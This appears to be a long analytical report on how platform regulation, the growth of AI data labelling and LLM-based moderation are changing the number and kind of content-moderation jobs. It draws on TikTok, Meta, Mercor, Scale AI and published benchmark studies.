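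The DSA replaced most of Germany's NetzDG in May 2024, and TikTok then cut its German-speaking moderators much more sharply than its English-speaking ones. The end of NetzDG's deadline for removing content may have contributed, but comparing two languages at one company isn't enough to separate its effect from that of automation or a decision to close a particular office.

NetzDG would make a good test of whether a law increases hiring. A researcher could compare the growth of Facebook's German-speaking team with that of its Italian- or Polish-speaking teams between 2016 and 2019, when the company was hiring in all three languages. If the German team grew faster only as the law's deadline approached, the law would be the most likely cause.

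The figures would have to include contractors and measure hours worked rather than the number of people. Changes in the number of posts and in the use of AI would have to be accounted for separately.

None of the evidence above allows such a comparison. The figure of 186 has no comparison group, the DSA counts have no earlier baseline, and the UK impact assessments are forecasts. The UK government plans to review the Online Safety Act within five years of its assessment. That review could provide better evidence if platforms disclose reviewers' hours for the UK before and after each change in Ofcom's codes.

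### Whether fewer reviewers means less protection

Unions and members of Parliament objected to TikTok's London cuts, saying the cuts would put users, including children, at greater risk. Their argument is strongest for material that software has not processed before, such as new images and conversations in which an adult is grooming a child. Experienced moderators can also notice new slang or new ways of approaching children before anyone has trained software to detect them.

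Poor reports can also waste investigators' time. Only slightly more than half of the reports the BKA receives from NCMEC are relevant under German criminal law, according to Meister. Some of the rest may be software errors, but others may concern material that is lawful in Germany and reportable in the United States. NCMEC found that more than 10% of companies' reports in 2025 lacked enough information to show where the offence took place. A reviewer could add missing details or stop an unfounded report before it reaches the police, though this check would also delay urgent cases.

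Companies also leave some judgements to NCMEC. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that submitted material marked only about 11,000. The reporting form has had an option to mark material as AI-generated since October 2023. Police need to know whether a picture shows a real child to judge how urgently to look for a victim, so a missing label can slow an investigation.

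TikTok responds that the reorganisation concentrates moderation in fewer places and uses better technology to make it faster and more effective. Software can remove a video before anyone watches it, including children who might otherwise see it before a moderator does. Automation also spares moderators some of the most disturbing material.

TikTok makes 94% of its EU removals without human review, but that figure does not show whether children see more harmful material after the cuts in reviewers. It leaves out harmful videos that nobody detected and does not distinguish correct removals from wrong ones. A better test would be to have independent reviewers judge random samples of posts that children saw before and after the cuts, then compare how much was harmful. Testing for grooming would need a different method, because researchers cannot freely sample private messages.

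Both sides could be right about different kinds of work. Replacing reviewers who confirm obvious nudity might do children little harm, while losing specialists in grooming or a less common language could do a great deal of harm. Platforms' published counts do not separate these groups, so when a total falls by several thousand moderators, readers cannot tell how many of each were lost.

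## Demand from generative AI

Generative AI appears to bring far more money into content review than child-safety law has so far. The companies that supply people to train and test AI models together took in several billion dollars in 2025 and 2026, and some are growing much faster than any forecast for content moderation. Much of the money goes to lawyers, doctors and programmers who work a few hours a week, and most of their work has little to do with harmful posts. This work is a poor substitute for the moderation jobs that TP, TikTok and Meta have cut, even if it adds a similar number of hours.

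### Where the work comes from

AI developers pay for human review at several stages, from training a model to dealing with what people do with it after its release.

| Work | What the person does | How close it is to moderation | What increases demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and rating examples | Writes a good answer or picks the better of two | Usually distant | New skills to teach a model |
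| Labelling harmful material | Sorts text or images by type of harm | Almost the same | New rules, languages and kinds of harm |
| Testing for harmful answers | Tries to make a model break its rules | Partly similar | New models and features |
| Review after release | Judges flagged conversations or AI-made uploads | The same | Use of the product, and how much software leaves to people |

A developer first trains a language model to predict text, which doesn't teach it to answer questions helpfully or to refuse dangerous requests. People then supply examples of the behaviour the developer wants. Some write answers from scratch. Others compare two of the model's answers and choose the better one, and the developer uses these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, that gives each answer a score r. In the usual method, the developer adjusts the scores until they predict the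 raters' choices through this formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the formula predicts that raters will prefer A about 73% of the time. The developer then trains the language model to give answers that score well, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The reward model can score millions of answers without more human ratings. The number of ratings a developer buys therefore depends mainly on how much it wants to teach its models, whereas a platform's need for moderators rises with the number of posts.

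People who label harmful material for AI developers do almost the same work as moderators. They read a passage or look at an image, compare it with a written policy and choose a category. But their labels train a filter or teach a model to refuse, so no user loses a post or appeals a decision. Labellers may also see more harmful material per hour than moderators, because developers collect it deliberately, while moderators' queues contain many harmless posts that users have reported.

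Testers, often called red teamers, try to make a model give a forbidden answer and record which attempts succeed. Like moderators, they need to know the rules and may see disturbing material. They also write the harmful requests themselves, and some tests need specialist knowledge, such as enough chemistry to tell whether instructions for making a poison would work. Developers need new tests for each major model, so this work recurs, unlike a one-off labelling job.

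After a chatbot is released, software may flag a conversation in which a user seems to be seeking help with a crime, and a person may then decide whether to suspend the account. The number of reviewers needed depends on how many conversations the software passes on. If a chatbot had a billion conversations a day and one in 10,000 went to a person for two minutes, the work would take about 600 full-time reviewers, each working 2,000 hours a year. At one in 1,000, it would take about 6,000.

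AI-made images and videos that people upload to social media go into the same review queues as other posts. Platforms' moderator head counts therefore include some people who review AI output, but don't show how much time they spend on it.

*Worker Discretion Advised* (Qian, Suh and colleagues, 2025) treats annotation, moderation and red teaming as one kind of work, "responsible AI content work", because all three can expose people to harmful material. It says generative AI has increased demand for this work but doesn't measure the increase. The grouping is useful for studying workers' health but less so for measuring the industry, because most of the revenue that labelling firms report comes from selling expertise in subjects such as law and programming.

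### What OpenAI's contracts in Kenya bought

In the best documented early case, Sama's workers in Kenya labelled toxic text for OpenAI in 2021 and 2022. At the agreed price of $12.50 an hour, the contracts, totalling $200,000, would pay for 16,000 hours of work, or eight people working full time for a year. Three dozen workers sharing those hours would each work about 440, or ten weeks of nine-hour shifts. At Perrigo's estimate of $1.32 to $2 an hour, their combined take-home pay would have been about $21,000 to $32,000, or 11 to 16% of what OpenAI agreed to spend. Sama cancelled the work early, so the actual hours and pay were probably lower.

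The contracts matter more for what they revealed about working conditions than for the jobs they created. A hundred contracts of the same size would employ about 800 people for a year. The detector OpenAI trained on the labels could check any number of conversations at little extra cost. Developers have probably bought many more such labels since, for more languages and for images, but they don't publish the amounts.

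### Estimates of the labelling market

Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025) estimates that the US data labelling market was worth $2.7–5.0 billion in 2024 and will reach $10.3–19.0 billion in 2030. The low and high estimates both imply growth of about 25% a year, so the forecast seems to apply one growth rate to an uncertain starting value. The 2030 range would then reflect uncertainty about the size of the market in 2024, but not about how fast it will grow.

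Scale AI, one of the largest labelling companies, commissioned the study from Oxford Economics, an established consultancy that surveyed about 900 US labellers. Scale AI sells labellers' work and relies heavily on contractors rather than employees, so it has an interest in showing that the industry is large and that its workers like being contractors.

If the US labelling market grew by 25% in 2025, it was worth $3.4–6.2 billion that year. Market Glass's figures imply that moderation services were worth about $4.3 billion worldwide. US spending on labelling may therefore have equalled global spending on moderation services, though the two figures may overlap, since some analysts count labelling as trust and safety work.

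Oxford Economics also estimates that the industry supported nearly 200,000 "flexible earning opportunities" in the United States in 2024, along with 9,000 full-time employee jobs. Most of the flexible work must be part-time, so the number of people doing it is a poor guide to the number of full-time jobs. Even if the whole $2.7–5.0 billion had gone to these 200,000 people, they would have averaged only $13,500 to $25,000 each, and labelling firms keep part of it. In the survey, 94% of labellers said the extra income had attracted them.

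The study estimates that the industry contributed $5.7 billion to US GDP in 2024, more than the upper estimate of the market's size. The GDP figure presumably includes spending by suppliers and workers. The study attributes another 25,000 full-time jobs, outside content review, to that spending.

### What the labelling companies earn

Most large labelling companies are private, so their revenue figures come from leaked documents, statements to investors and outside estimates.

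| Company | Revenue | Period | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $614m | First half of 2026 | Gross revenue in company documents |
| Mercor | $3.0bn | End of October 2026 | Estimated annualised gross revenue |
| Surge AI | $1.4bn | 2025 | Reported annual revenue |
| Scale AI | About $870m | 2024 | Estimated annual revenue |
| Scale AI | $1bn | 2025 | Annual run rate |

Mercor, founded in 2023, recruits specialists and sells their time to AI developers. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. That implies revenue of about $361 million in 2025. Chief executive Brendan Foody wrote that annualised revenue had passed $2 billion in June, according to Riley (2026), *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation*. Investment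 research firm Sacra's profile, *Mercor*, estimates $3 billion by the end of October.

Annualised revenue, or run rate, is usually one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so it exceeds actual yearly revenue when a company is growing quickly. Mercor's $2 billion run rate means it took in about $167 million in June, more than a quarter of its revenue for the half-year. Sacra puts the company's run rate at the end of 2025 at $760 million, more than twice its revenue for the year. Comparing Mercor's run rate with another company's annual revenue therefore exaggerates Mercor's size.

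Mercor's revenue is also gross, meaning it includes the money the company passes on to contractors. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, says that contractors receive about two-thirds of it. Mercor's gross margin rose from 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and the company expects 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. At 56%, contractors would receive less than 44% of revenue, which would have to be about 50% higher than it is now for them to earn the same total.

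The San Francisco company Surge AI had grown to more than $1 billion in annual revenue by mid-2025 without outside investment, according to a Reuters report relayed by SiliconANGLE (2025). *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) gives its revenue for all of 2025 as $1.4 billion.

Scale AI's figures are harder to reconcile. Outlook Business (2025) gives estimated revenue of $870 million in 2024 and a projection of $2 billion for 2025. Heath (2026) reports in *Scale's new CEO on life after the $14.5 billion Meta deal* that the company had its best year in 2025 and reached a run rate of $1 billion, which is about 15% above its estimated 2024 revenue and half the projection. But Sacra's *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus* estimates that Scale's run rate was already $1.5 billion at the end of 2024, which would make the $1 billion a fall of a third. The two 2024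 estimates can both be right only if Scale's revenue surged briefly at the end of that year and then dropped.

Scale lost business after Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025. Labelling companies see their clients' unreleased models and plans, so Meta's rivals had a reason to leave. Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale in 2025 before it pulled back, and OpenAI also wound down its work with the company. Scale's competitors Turing, Invisible Technologies and Labelbox reported new business from worried clients. Some of their growth therefore came from work moving between suppliers, as happens when a platform changes outsourcer.

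Even so, total spending is probably growing at least as fast as Oxford Economics forecast. If it grew 25% a year, the US market would be worth $4.2–7.8 billion in 2026. Mercor's October run rate, Surge's 2025 revenue and Scale's 2025 run rate add up to $5.4 billion, without counting their competitors. The comparison is rough, because the three companies also sell outside the United States, and Scale sells AI applications as well as labels.

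A few buyers provide much of this money. Makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run, accounted for 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026. Meta stopped working with Mercor after a cyberattack and, according to 茄子, had not resumed by July. Mercor, which is raising money, tells investors it expects these developers to supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030, as other businesses pay it to test AI agents (models that carry out tasks) on those businesses' own work.

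Outsourcers report growth in labelling too, but they disclose less. TP, for example, does not publish its revenue from labelling separately.

### From general labellers to paid experts

AI developers have shifted towards more specialised workers since the Kenyan contracts. Sama's workers needed to read English and follow a policy. Mercor supplies lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers with doctorates to judge answers that a general rater could not reliably check. Sacra describes a move from large pools of general labellers to smaller groups of verified experts.

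The change follows from how people train models. A rater adds information only by noticing something that the model gets wrong. Once a model answers everyday questions well, an untrained person choosing between two good answers adds little information, and may reward the one that merely sounds better. Finding an error in a tax calculation or a drug dose still takes someone who knows the subject. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) makes a version of this argument, claiming that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models become more capable. Foody's company sells that knowledge. The same reasoning suggests that if models come to match specialists in a field, those specialists' labels will also lose value.

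Expert work can also involve far fewer examples than the tens of thousands of passages OpenAI sent to Kenya, with each example taking much more time. According to Sacra, Mercor built a benchmark of 200 cases from banking, law, consulting and medicine, and a model trained on nearly 2,000 of Mercor's cases ranked first on the benchmark's corporate law section.

The price per hour has risen even more sharply. Sacra puts average pay for Mercor's experts at more than $85 an hour. If two-thirds of revenue goes to contractors, clients pay roughly $127 an hour, ten times what OpenAI agreed to pay Sama. The worker's share of the price has also risen, from 11–16% at Sama to about two-thirds at Mercor. This comparison makes Mercor look somewhat better than it should, because Sama's price also covered its overheads, while Mercor's contractors bear some of their own costs.

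Prices have risen, so a dollar now buys far fewer hours of work. At $12.50 an hour, $3 billion would pay for 240 million hours, or 120,000 full-time jobs. At $127 an hour, it would pay for about 24 million hours, or 12,000 jobs. Revenue at labelling companies can therefore rise quickly while the industry employs fewer people.

Foody writes that more than five million experts in Mercor's network are "getting paid" to train AI models, but most of them have probably only signed up. Sacra counts more than 30,000 contractors active each week and 100,000 hired to date. Two-thirds of $3 billion, shared among five million people, would be $400 a year each, which is too little to live on.

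Mercor's contractors also appear to work short hours. Sacra cites payments to contractors of more than $2 million a day, or $14 million a week. At $85 an hour, that is about 165,000 hours a week, or five and a half hours for each of 30,000 people. The figures come from different dates, so the true average could be somewhat higher or lower.

Scale AI cut jobs while demand for experts was rising. In July 2025 it announced that it would lay off 14% of its staff and stop working with 500 of its thousands of contractors, according to OODA Loop. Jason Droege, then interim chief executive, told staff that the labelling business had hired too many people too quickly, and cited shifts in demand. Scale AI lost clients after the Meta deal and would have had to make cuts even without a move away from general raters, so the layoffs are only partial evidence of a move to experts.

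Scale, which once led the market, has cut specialists too. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Scale dismissed dozens of people from the team that refines models for leading AI developers. The company said it was still investing in that business. But *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (Dina, 2026) reports that Scale's applications business was on track to overtake its data business, which supplies people to train AI, within 18 months. Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025) had already described a move beyond labelling, with a focus on government clients.

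### Models that label for other models

A developer can also use a strong model to produce training data. The model writes thousands of answers for a new model to copy, or grades the new model's answers against written instructions. People still write the instructions and check samples of the results, but they no longer label every item.

Nvidia trains its Nemotron models on both AI-generated and human-labelled data, according to 金融界's *数据标注商Mercor估值飙升至200亿美元 英伟达(NVDA.US)或参投以加码开源AI* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Nvidia relies heavily on AI-generated data, yet it paid Mercor tens of millions of dollars in a single quarter for data labelled by specialists in law, finance and science. It also collects data from developers who use Nemotron models through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many suppliers. These developers produce useful examples in their own work,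 so Nvidia doesn't have to pay labellers to invent them.

Nvidia's purchases show that synthetic data and expert labels can grow together, but Nvidia might have spent far more on people if it had no synthetic data. Synthetic data competes most directly with cheap labelling, where a model can already do what a general labeller does.

Simulated workplaces can also reduce the need for ratings. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, a New York start-up that had recreated hundreds of business applications in which AI agents can practise. There, software can often check whether an agent has completed a task, such as filing an invoice correctly, so no one needs to rate each attempt. Some researchers expect these environments to replace human feedback for certain tasks, according to 茄子. People must still design the tasks and checks, but this requires programmers and experienced office workers more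 than raters.

Automation may also change what the remaining general labellers see. Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) write in *Locating Risk* that as software takes over routine labelling, human workers increasingly get complex and sensitive material, such as hate speech or accounts of trauma. They draw this claim from earlier research, not from their own interviews with 23 people who design labelling tasks, and they give no figure for how much the mix has changed. The claim does match the pattern in moderation, where software handles the clear-cut cases first.

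### Whether labelling replaces lost moderation jobs

Labelling revenue has grown by much more than moderation revenue has shrunk. By Sacra's estimates, Mercor's annualised revenue rose by about $2.2 billion between the end of 2025 and October 2026, roughly six times the $360 million a year that TP appears to have lost in trust and safety.

The gap in hours is much smaller. At $127 an hour, Mercor's extra revenue would buy about 17.6 million hours, or 8,800 full-time jobs. TP's loss would equal between 3,600 jobs at US prices and 14,400 at Kenyan prices. Mercor's growth alone could therefore have added about as many hours as TP lost, although some of that growth came from other labelling companies.

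The people who do these hours are probably different, however. At five or six hours a week each, it would take more than 60,000 contractors to do the work of 8,800 full-time jobs. A moderator who loses a full-time job can't replace the income with a few hours a week unless the hourly pay is very high, and the best-paid projects are for specialists. Contractors also have no guarantee of more work when a project ends.

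The lack of a degree alone probably does not keep moderators out. Oxford Economics found that 84% of the US labellers it surveyed had at least a bachelor's degree. But Pidoux and colleagues note that the five African Content Moderators Union members who helped write their study also have degrees, in subjects such as psychology and management. Mercor's clients want people with professional experience in particular fields, often in the countries where they sell their products. Knowledge of Kenyan law or accounting is less useful to a developer whose customers are mostly American companies.

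Language skills could help some former moderators move into AI labelling. A German-speaking moderator whom TikTok no longer needs could rate a model's German answers, and developers need speakers of many languages to test whether a model follows its rules in each one. The labelling companies don't publish their contractors' languages or previous jobs, so the number of moderators who have made this move is unknown.

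Location matters for similar reasons. Pidoux and colleagues mapped 17 labelling and moderation firms across 43 of Africa's 55 countries, mostly serving North American and European clients. These firms could in principle give labelling work to moderators who lose their jobs. Yet most of the workers in their survey were out of work while spending on labelling was rising in the United States. Although the survey relied on a union's network, it suggests that rising demand in one country doesn't quickly create jobs in another.

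An outsourcer can move staff between jobs more easily than a worker can move between companies. TaskUs already uses moderators to label harmful content and test models. If a client cuts its moderation contract while an AI developer orders more safety testing, the same office may do both kinds of work. This benefits workers at outsourcers that win such contracts. But TP also buys labelling through a crowdsourcing platform, whose workers are not necessarily its former moderators.

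Moderators are best prepared for labelling harmful material and testing models, which are also among the most distressing jobs. Those who move into this work through a crowdsourcing platform can lose the support that some employers offer. Crowdworkers are less likely than employed moderators to have access to counselling or a personnel department, according to Qian, Suh and colleagues, who held design sessions with 15 task creators, 11 workers and three platform representatives. The workers wanted specific warnings before accepting a task, but some task creators feared that detailed warnings would discourage workers from taking part.

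## AI systems that take over the reviewing

The models that labellers help to train can also do moderators' work. A large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on large amounts of text, can apply a platform's written policy to a post. By June 2026 Meta had reportedly moved about half of its human review requests to LLMs. In tests outside the platforms, LLMs cost a small fraction of what reviewers did but made more mistakes than professionals. The number of reviewing jobs now depends on whether review work grows faster than software takes it over.

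### How an LLM applies a written policy

Older moderation software consists mainly of classifiers. A classifier learns fixed categories from examples that people have labelled. To detect nudity, for example, a platform trains a classifier on many images marked "nude" or "not nude", and the classifier then scores each new image. If the platform changes its definition of nudity, people may have to label new examples before engineers can retrain the classifier.

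An LLM can work from instructions instead. The platform gives the model its policy, the post and a question, and the model answers with, for example, the name of the broken rule or the word "safe". Because the model has learned from a wide range of ordinary text, it can often interpret a joke or an insult that no labelled example covers. The platform can change a rule by editing the policy.

AI models moderate badly when given only a short policy. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the rules of Bluesky, a social network whose posts and moderation labels are public. The paper split the policy into 242 words of definitions, 1,574 words of reasons, and 1,198 words on the scope of each rule and its exceptions. With only the definitions, the models flagged far more posts than people did. Adding the scope and exceptions roughly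 halved the number of flags. Meta's policy, at about 26,300 words, is almost nine times as long as Bluesky's.

Running an LLM on every upload is expensive, so a platform may filter uploads first. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Filter-And-Refine*, describe a system that TikTok built for its own videos. A cheap program compares each new video with a bank of known high-risk videos and clears 97.5% of them. The LLM examines the other 2.5% and answers yes or no to a question about a violation. The system turns the model's raw scores for the two answers, s_yes and s_no, into a probability:

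P(yes) = e^(s_yes) ÷ (e^(s_yes) + e^(s_no))

TikTok can choose how high this probability must be before it acts. A higher threshold causes fewer wrong removals and more misses.

Researchers usually measure both kinds of mistake. Precision is the share of flagged posts that really break a rule, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system flags. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

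On 50,000 videos that TikTok's filter had flagged, the LLM reached an F1 score of 0.61, compared with 0.37 for a classifier. In live tests on 12 kinds of violation, the new system took 41% more automatic action, with higher precision. But harmful videos that don't resemble known ones may never reach the LLM. The test didn't measure how often this happens, because it left out every video the filter had cleared.

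### Meta's move away from outside reviewers

On 19 March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors to enforce its rules. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of those vendors and describes the new tools as based on LLMs. Meta said it would use them only where they consistently did better than its existing methods. In early tests the tools caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta wants to automate repetitive reviews of graphic content and enforcement against scams and drug sales, where offenders keep changing their tactics.

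The change then happened faster than "the next few years" suggests. In June the Financial Times reported that LLMs had replaced half of all human review requests at Meta, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta planned to raise the share to more than 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. Social Media Today's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) applies the 90% to almost all decisions about posts and ads. The narrower target is more likely to be right, because heise and The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* both limit it to certain types of content.

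Meta says it is doing this to improve quality, citing internal tests in which LLMs made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations. These are relative figures, so the actual differences could be small. Accenture's workers said they risked their jobs if they made mistakes in more than 5% of decisions. At a 5% error rate, a 13% reduction would mean six or seven fewer mistakes per 1,000 decisions. Outsiders can't judge the result without knowing which posts and languages Meta tested and who decided the correct answers.

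Some employees told the Financial Times that the rollout was too fast, that the models removed or hid harmless posts, and that Meta did not measure the models' performance well enough. Meta rejects this criticism. It also denies that it is making the change to save money, although the newspaper's sources expected the change to save billions of dollars a year and help pay for Meta's AI investments.

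Savings of that size would be hard to get from reviewers alone. Facebook paid Accenture at most about $100,000 a year per reviewer, so 15,000 reviewers at that price would cost $1.5 billion. Replacing 90% of them would save less than $1.4 billion, before subtracting the cost of running the models. The sources may have included savings in other areas, such as customer support, or their estimate may be too high.

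Contractors are losing jobs first. According to *The Repost* (2026), a newsletter from RMIT University in Australia, Meta's cuts threatened more than a thousand jobs in Dublin, 720 of them at a contractor that does moderation and AI training. TikTok planned to cut 300 jobs there, mostly in trust and safety. It cited new technology but also mentioned possible "business partnerships", so it may send some of that work to other firms.

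### What removal figures leave out

TikTok made 94.1% of its removals in the EU without human review in the first half of 2026, but that share has not risen steadily worldwide. Software made 186.6 million of TikTok's 204.5 million video removals in the third quarter of 2025, or 91%, according to Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report*. In the fourth quarter it made 152.6 million of 175.3 million, or 87%, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. Removals not made by software rose from 17.9 million to 22.7 million, while the total fell.

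Like the EU figure, these shares leave out what TikTok misses. Let A be the number of removals by software, H the number by people and M the number of harmful posts that nobody removes:

automated share of removals = A ÷ (A + H)

share of harmful posts caught = (A + H) ÷ (A + H + M)

M appears only in the second formula. Suppose software removes 94 harmful posts and people remove six. If the platform then dismisses half its reviewers and the rest find only three, the automated share rises from 94% to about 97%, although the platform misses three more harmful posts.

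TikTok also reported that it had confirmed 97.6% of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 as correct, according to Social Media Today. This figure too measures precision, so it doesn't count the violations that the systems missed. TikTok removed 112 million items in the EU in that period, 93.8% of them automatically, so an error rate of 2.4% would mean about 2.5 million wrong removals.

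The total is far higher than the 27.8 million removals that TikTok (2025) reported for the first half of that year, but the later report was the first to count comments, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* (2026). The rise therefore doesn't show that TikTok's systems found four times as much harmful material.

In a random sample of Bluesky posts, Majumdar and colleagues found that every post Bluesky's system had flagged was harmful, but that it had flagged only 12% of the harmful posts. Its precision was therefore 100% and its recall 12%. If a platform publishes only precision, readers can't tell how many harmful posts its system missed.

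Meta publishes a more useful figure, prevalence, which estimates how much of what users see breaks its rules. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put the prevalence of violent and graphic material on Facebook at 0.15–0.16% in late 2025. The estimate depends on people labelling samples. On Instagram, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% after Meta changed how it trained reviewers and organised their work. Meta plans to use AI to help measure prevalence in its next reports. The estimate will then leave out any rule-breaking posts that both the measuring and enforcing systems fail to recognise.

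Meta also reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content in a recent quarter. This is a share of everything people posted rather than of what Meta removed, so it could mean up to 100 million wrong removals for every 100 billion posts.

Outside researchers can roughly measure how much harmful content remains visible. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (Saffari and Pierri, 2026) used test accounts in France, Italy and Sweden with stated ages of 13, 16, 19 and 40. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then classified a sample of the videos TikTok showed them. When the accounts only scrolled, the model classified between 23% and 49% of videos as harmful, depending on age and country. Sexually suggestive videos were the most common type, and many may not be serious enough for TikTok to remove.

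The researchers first compared the model with native speakers on 300 videos. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The best model reached a kappa of 0.42, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The audit cost only about $50 in model fees, but its percentages are too uncertain to show how much TikTok's own systems miss.

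### Tests against people

The most direct comparison of AI with professional reviewers comes from advertising. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with professional reviewers on the same 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. The models and reviewers judged whether each video belonged to a category that some advertisers avoid: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and war; or children's content. A senior colleague checked a sample of the reviewers' work to measure their accuracy.

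Human reviewers cost $974 for the whole set, or about 65 cents a video. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, one of the two most accurate models, cost $28, or about 2 cents a video. But the models had difficulty with context. Two of them misclassified a video titled "grass dealer", about a lawn care company, as being about drugs. All six put a Japanese video about caffeine addiction in the drugs category.

The researchers work for Zefr, which sells brand-safety services to advertisers. The categories are simpler than many platform rules, and the reviewers' score may be too high because they supplied the original labels and the senior colleague checked only a sample.

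Majumdar and colleagues' test is closer to ordinary moderation. They collected 4,000 Bluesky posts in four equal groups: random posts, posts Bluesky had flagged, similar posts it had not flagged, and posts from verified organisations. Two researchers judged every post, and a third settled disagreements. The models received the full policy.

| Material | Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
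| Random Bluesky posts | Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Random Bluesky posts | Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Random Bluesky posts | GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Random Bluesky posts | Bluesky's own system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Videos in three advertising categories | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Videos in three advertising categories | Professional reviewers | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

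The scores for the two kinds of material are not comparable. More than half of the advertising videos belonged to a category the models had to find, whereas people judged only 2.7% of the random Bluesky posts harmful. When harmful posts are rare, even a small rate of false alarms lowers precision sharply. The Bluesky sample also contained only about 25 harmful posts, so catching one more or one fewer would change recall by about four percentage points.

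Gemini 3.5 performed much better on the posts that resembled those Bluesky had flagged. People judged 35% of this group harmful, and the model found 87% of the harmful posts, with a precision of 0.80. Models built for safety did worse than general ones. On the random posts, Llama Guard, which Meta designed to detect unsafe chatbot requests and answers, scored 0.14, while the general model it was built from scored 0.44.

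Some of the remaining errors may have no clear right answer. When Gemma 4 and another model disagreed about a post, two of the researchers judged which decision was better, but their agreement with each other was low (a kappa of 0.27). One model often labelled a post "rude" where the other found it acceptable, and people disagree about such posts too. The researchers were not professional moderators, who might have agreed more often.

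Judging the 4,000 posts with the full policy cost up to $49 with Gemini 3.5, or 1.2 cents a post. A person who reviews 100 posts an hour costs 12.5 cents a post at Sama's rate in Kenya and 50 cents at Accenture's in the United States, so the model is about 10 to 40 times cheaper. Bluesky had about 3.7 million posts a day in 2025, and checking them all with the model would cost roughly $45,000 a day, which explains why TikTok uses a cheap filter first.

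Developers have since replaced the models used in both tests with stronger ones, so the results probably understate what AI can now do. Models that anyone can download have improved quickly. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) describes an earlier test in which Llama 2, then a leading downloadable model, judged toxic comments correctly only 63% of the time. Gemma 4, also downloadable, came closer to Gemini 3.5 on Bluesky's random posts than GPT-5.6 did.

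### Which cases still go to people

Meta says people will still play a key role in its riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. RMIT adds that companies may need a person in the process for legal reasons or to protect their reputation.

A platform can also let the model's own uncertainty decide. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) treats the choice as a way to minimise cost. In its simplest form, a platform passes a case to a person when

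p × E > R

where p is the chance that the model is wrong, E is the cost of a wrong decision and R is the cost of human review. This assumes that the person always decides correctly. If a mistake costs the platform $10 and a review costs 50 cents, it should pass on any case in which the model has more than a 5% chance of being wrong. At 12.5 cents a review, the threshold falls to 1.25%, so cheap labour makes it worthwhile to send more cases to people. A platform that pays little for its mistakes would send hardly any.

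This method works only if the model can tell when it is likely to be wrong. Reclaimed slurs, which people use with pride, are a hard case. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of specialised moderation models, compared the models' decisions on these uses with those of human annotators. One model, WildGuard, was right only 37% of the time. Even models that identified reclaimed slurs fairly well tended to treat them as hateful or toxic.

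Meta says its new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. Coverage does not guarantee accuracy, and the models that Levi and colleagues tested did worse on videos in languages other than English. APC, a network of civil society groups, argues in *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* (2026) that weaker safety teams do the most harm to people in politically unstable places, where online abuse can turn into violence.

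LLMs can also help the reviewers who remain. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) proposes that a model point reviewers to the relevant part of the policy and suggest reasons in difficult cases. This could make decisions more consistent. It would also reduce the number of reviewers needed if it made each decision faster.

### Moderators' decisions as training data

Meta trains its LLMs, as well as its older software, on reviewers' decisions. According to heise, the company trained the LLMs partly on past appeal decisions. These make good examples because they often concern doubtful posts that someone has examined more than once. Meta first used Google's Gemini and later told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark.

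In TikTok's experiment, training on moderation decisions raised a general model's score from 0.31, which was lower than the old classifier's, to 0.61. Wang and colleagues trained the model on about 100,000 videos with moderation labels. At a minute each, labelling them would take about 1,700 hours, less than a year's work for one person.

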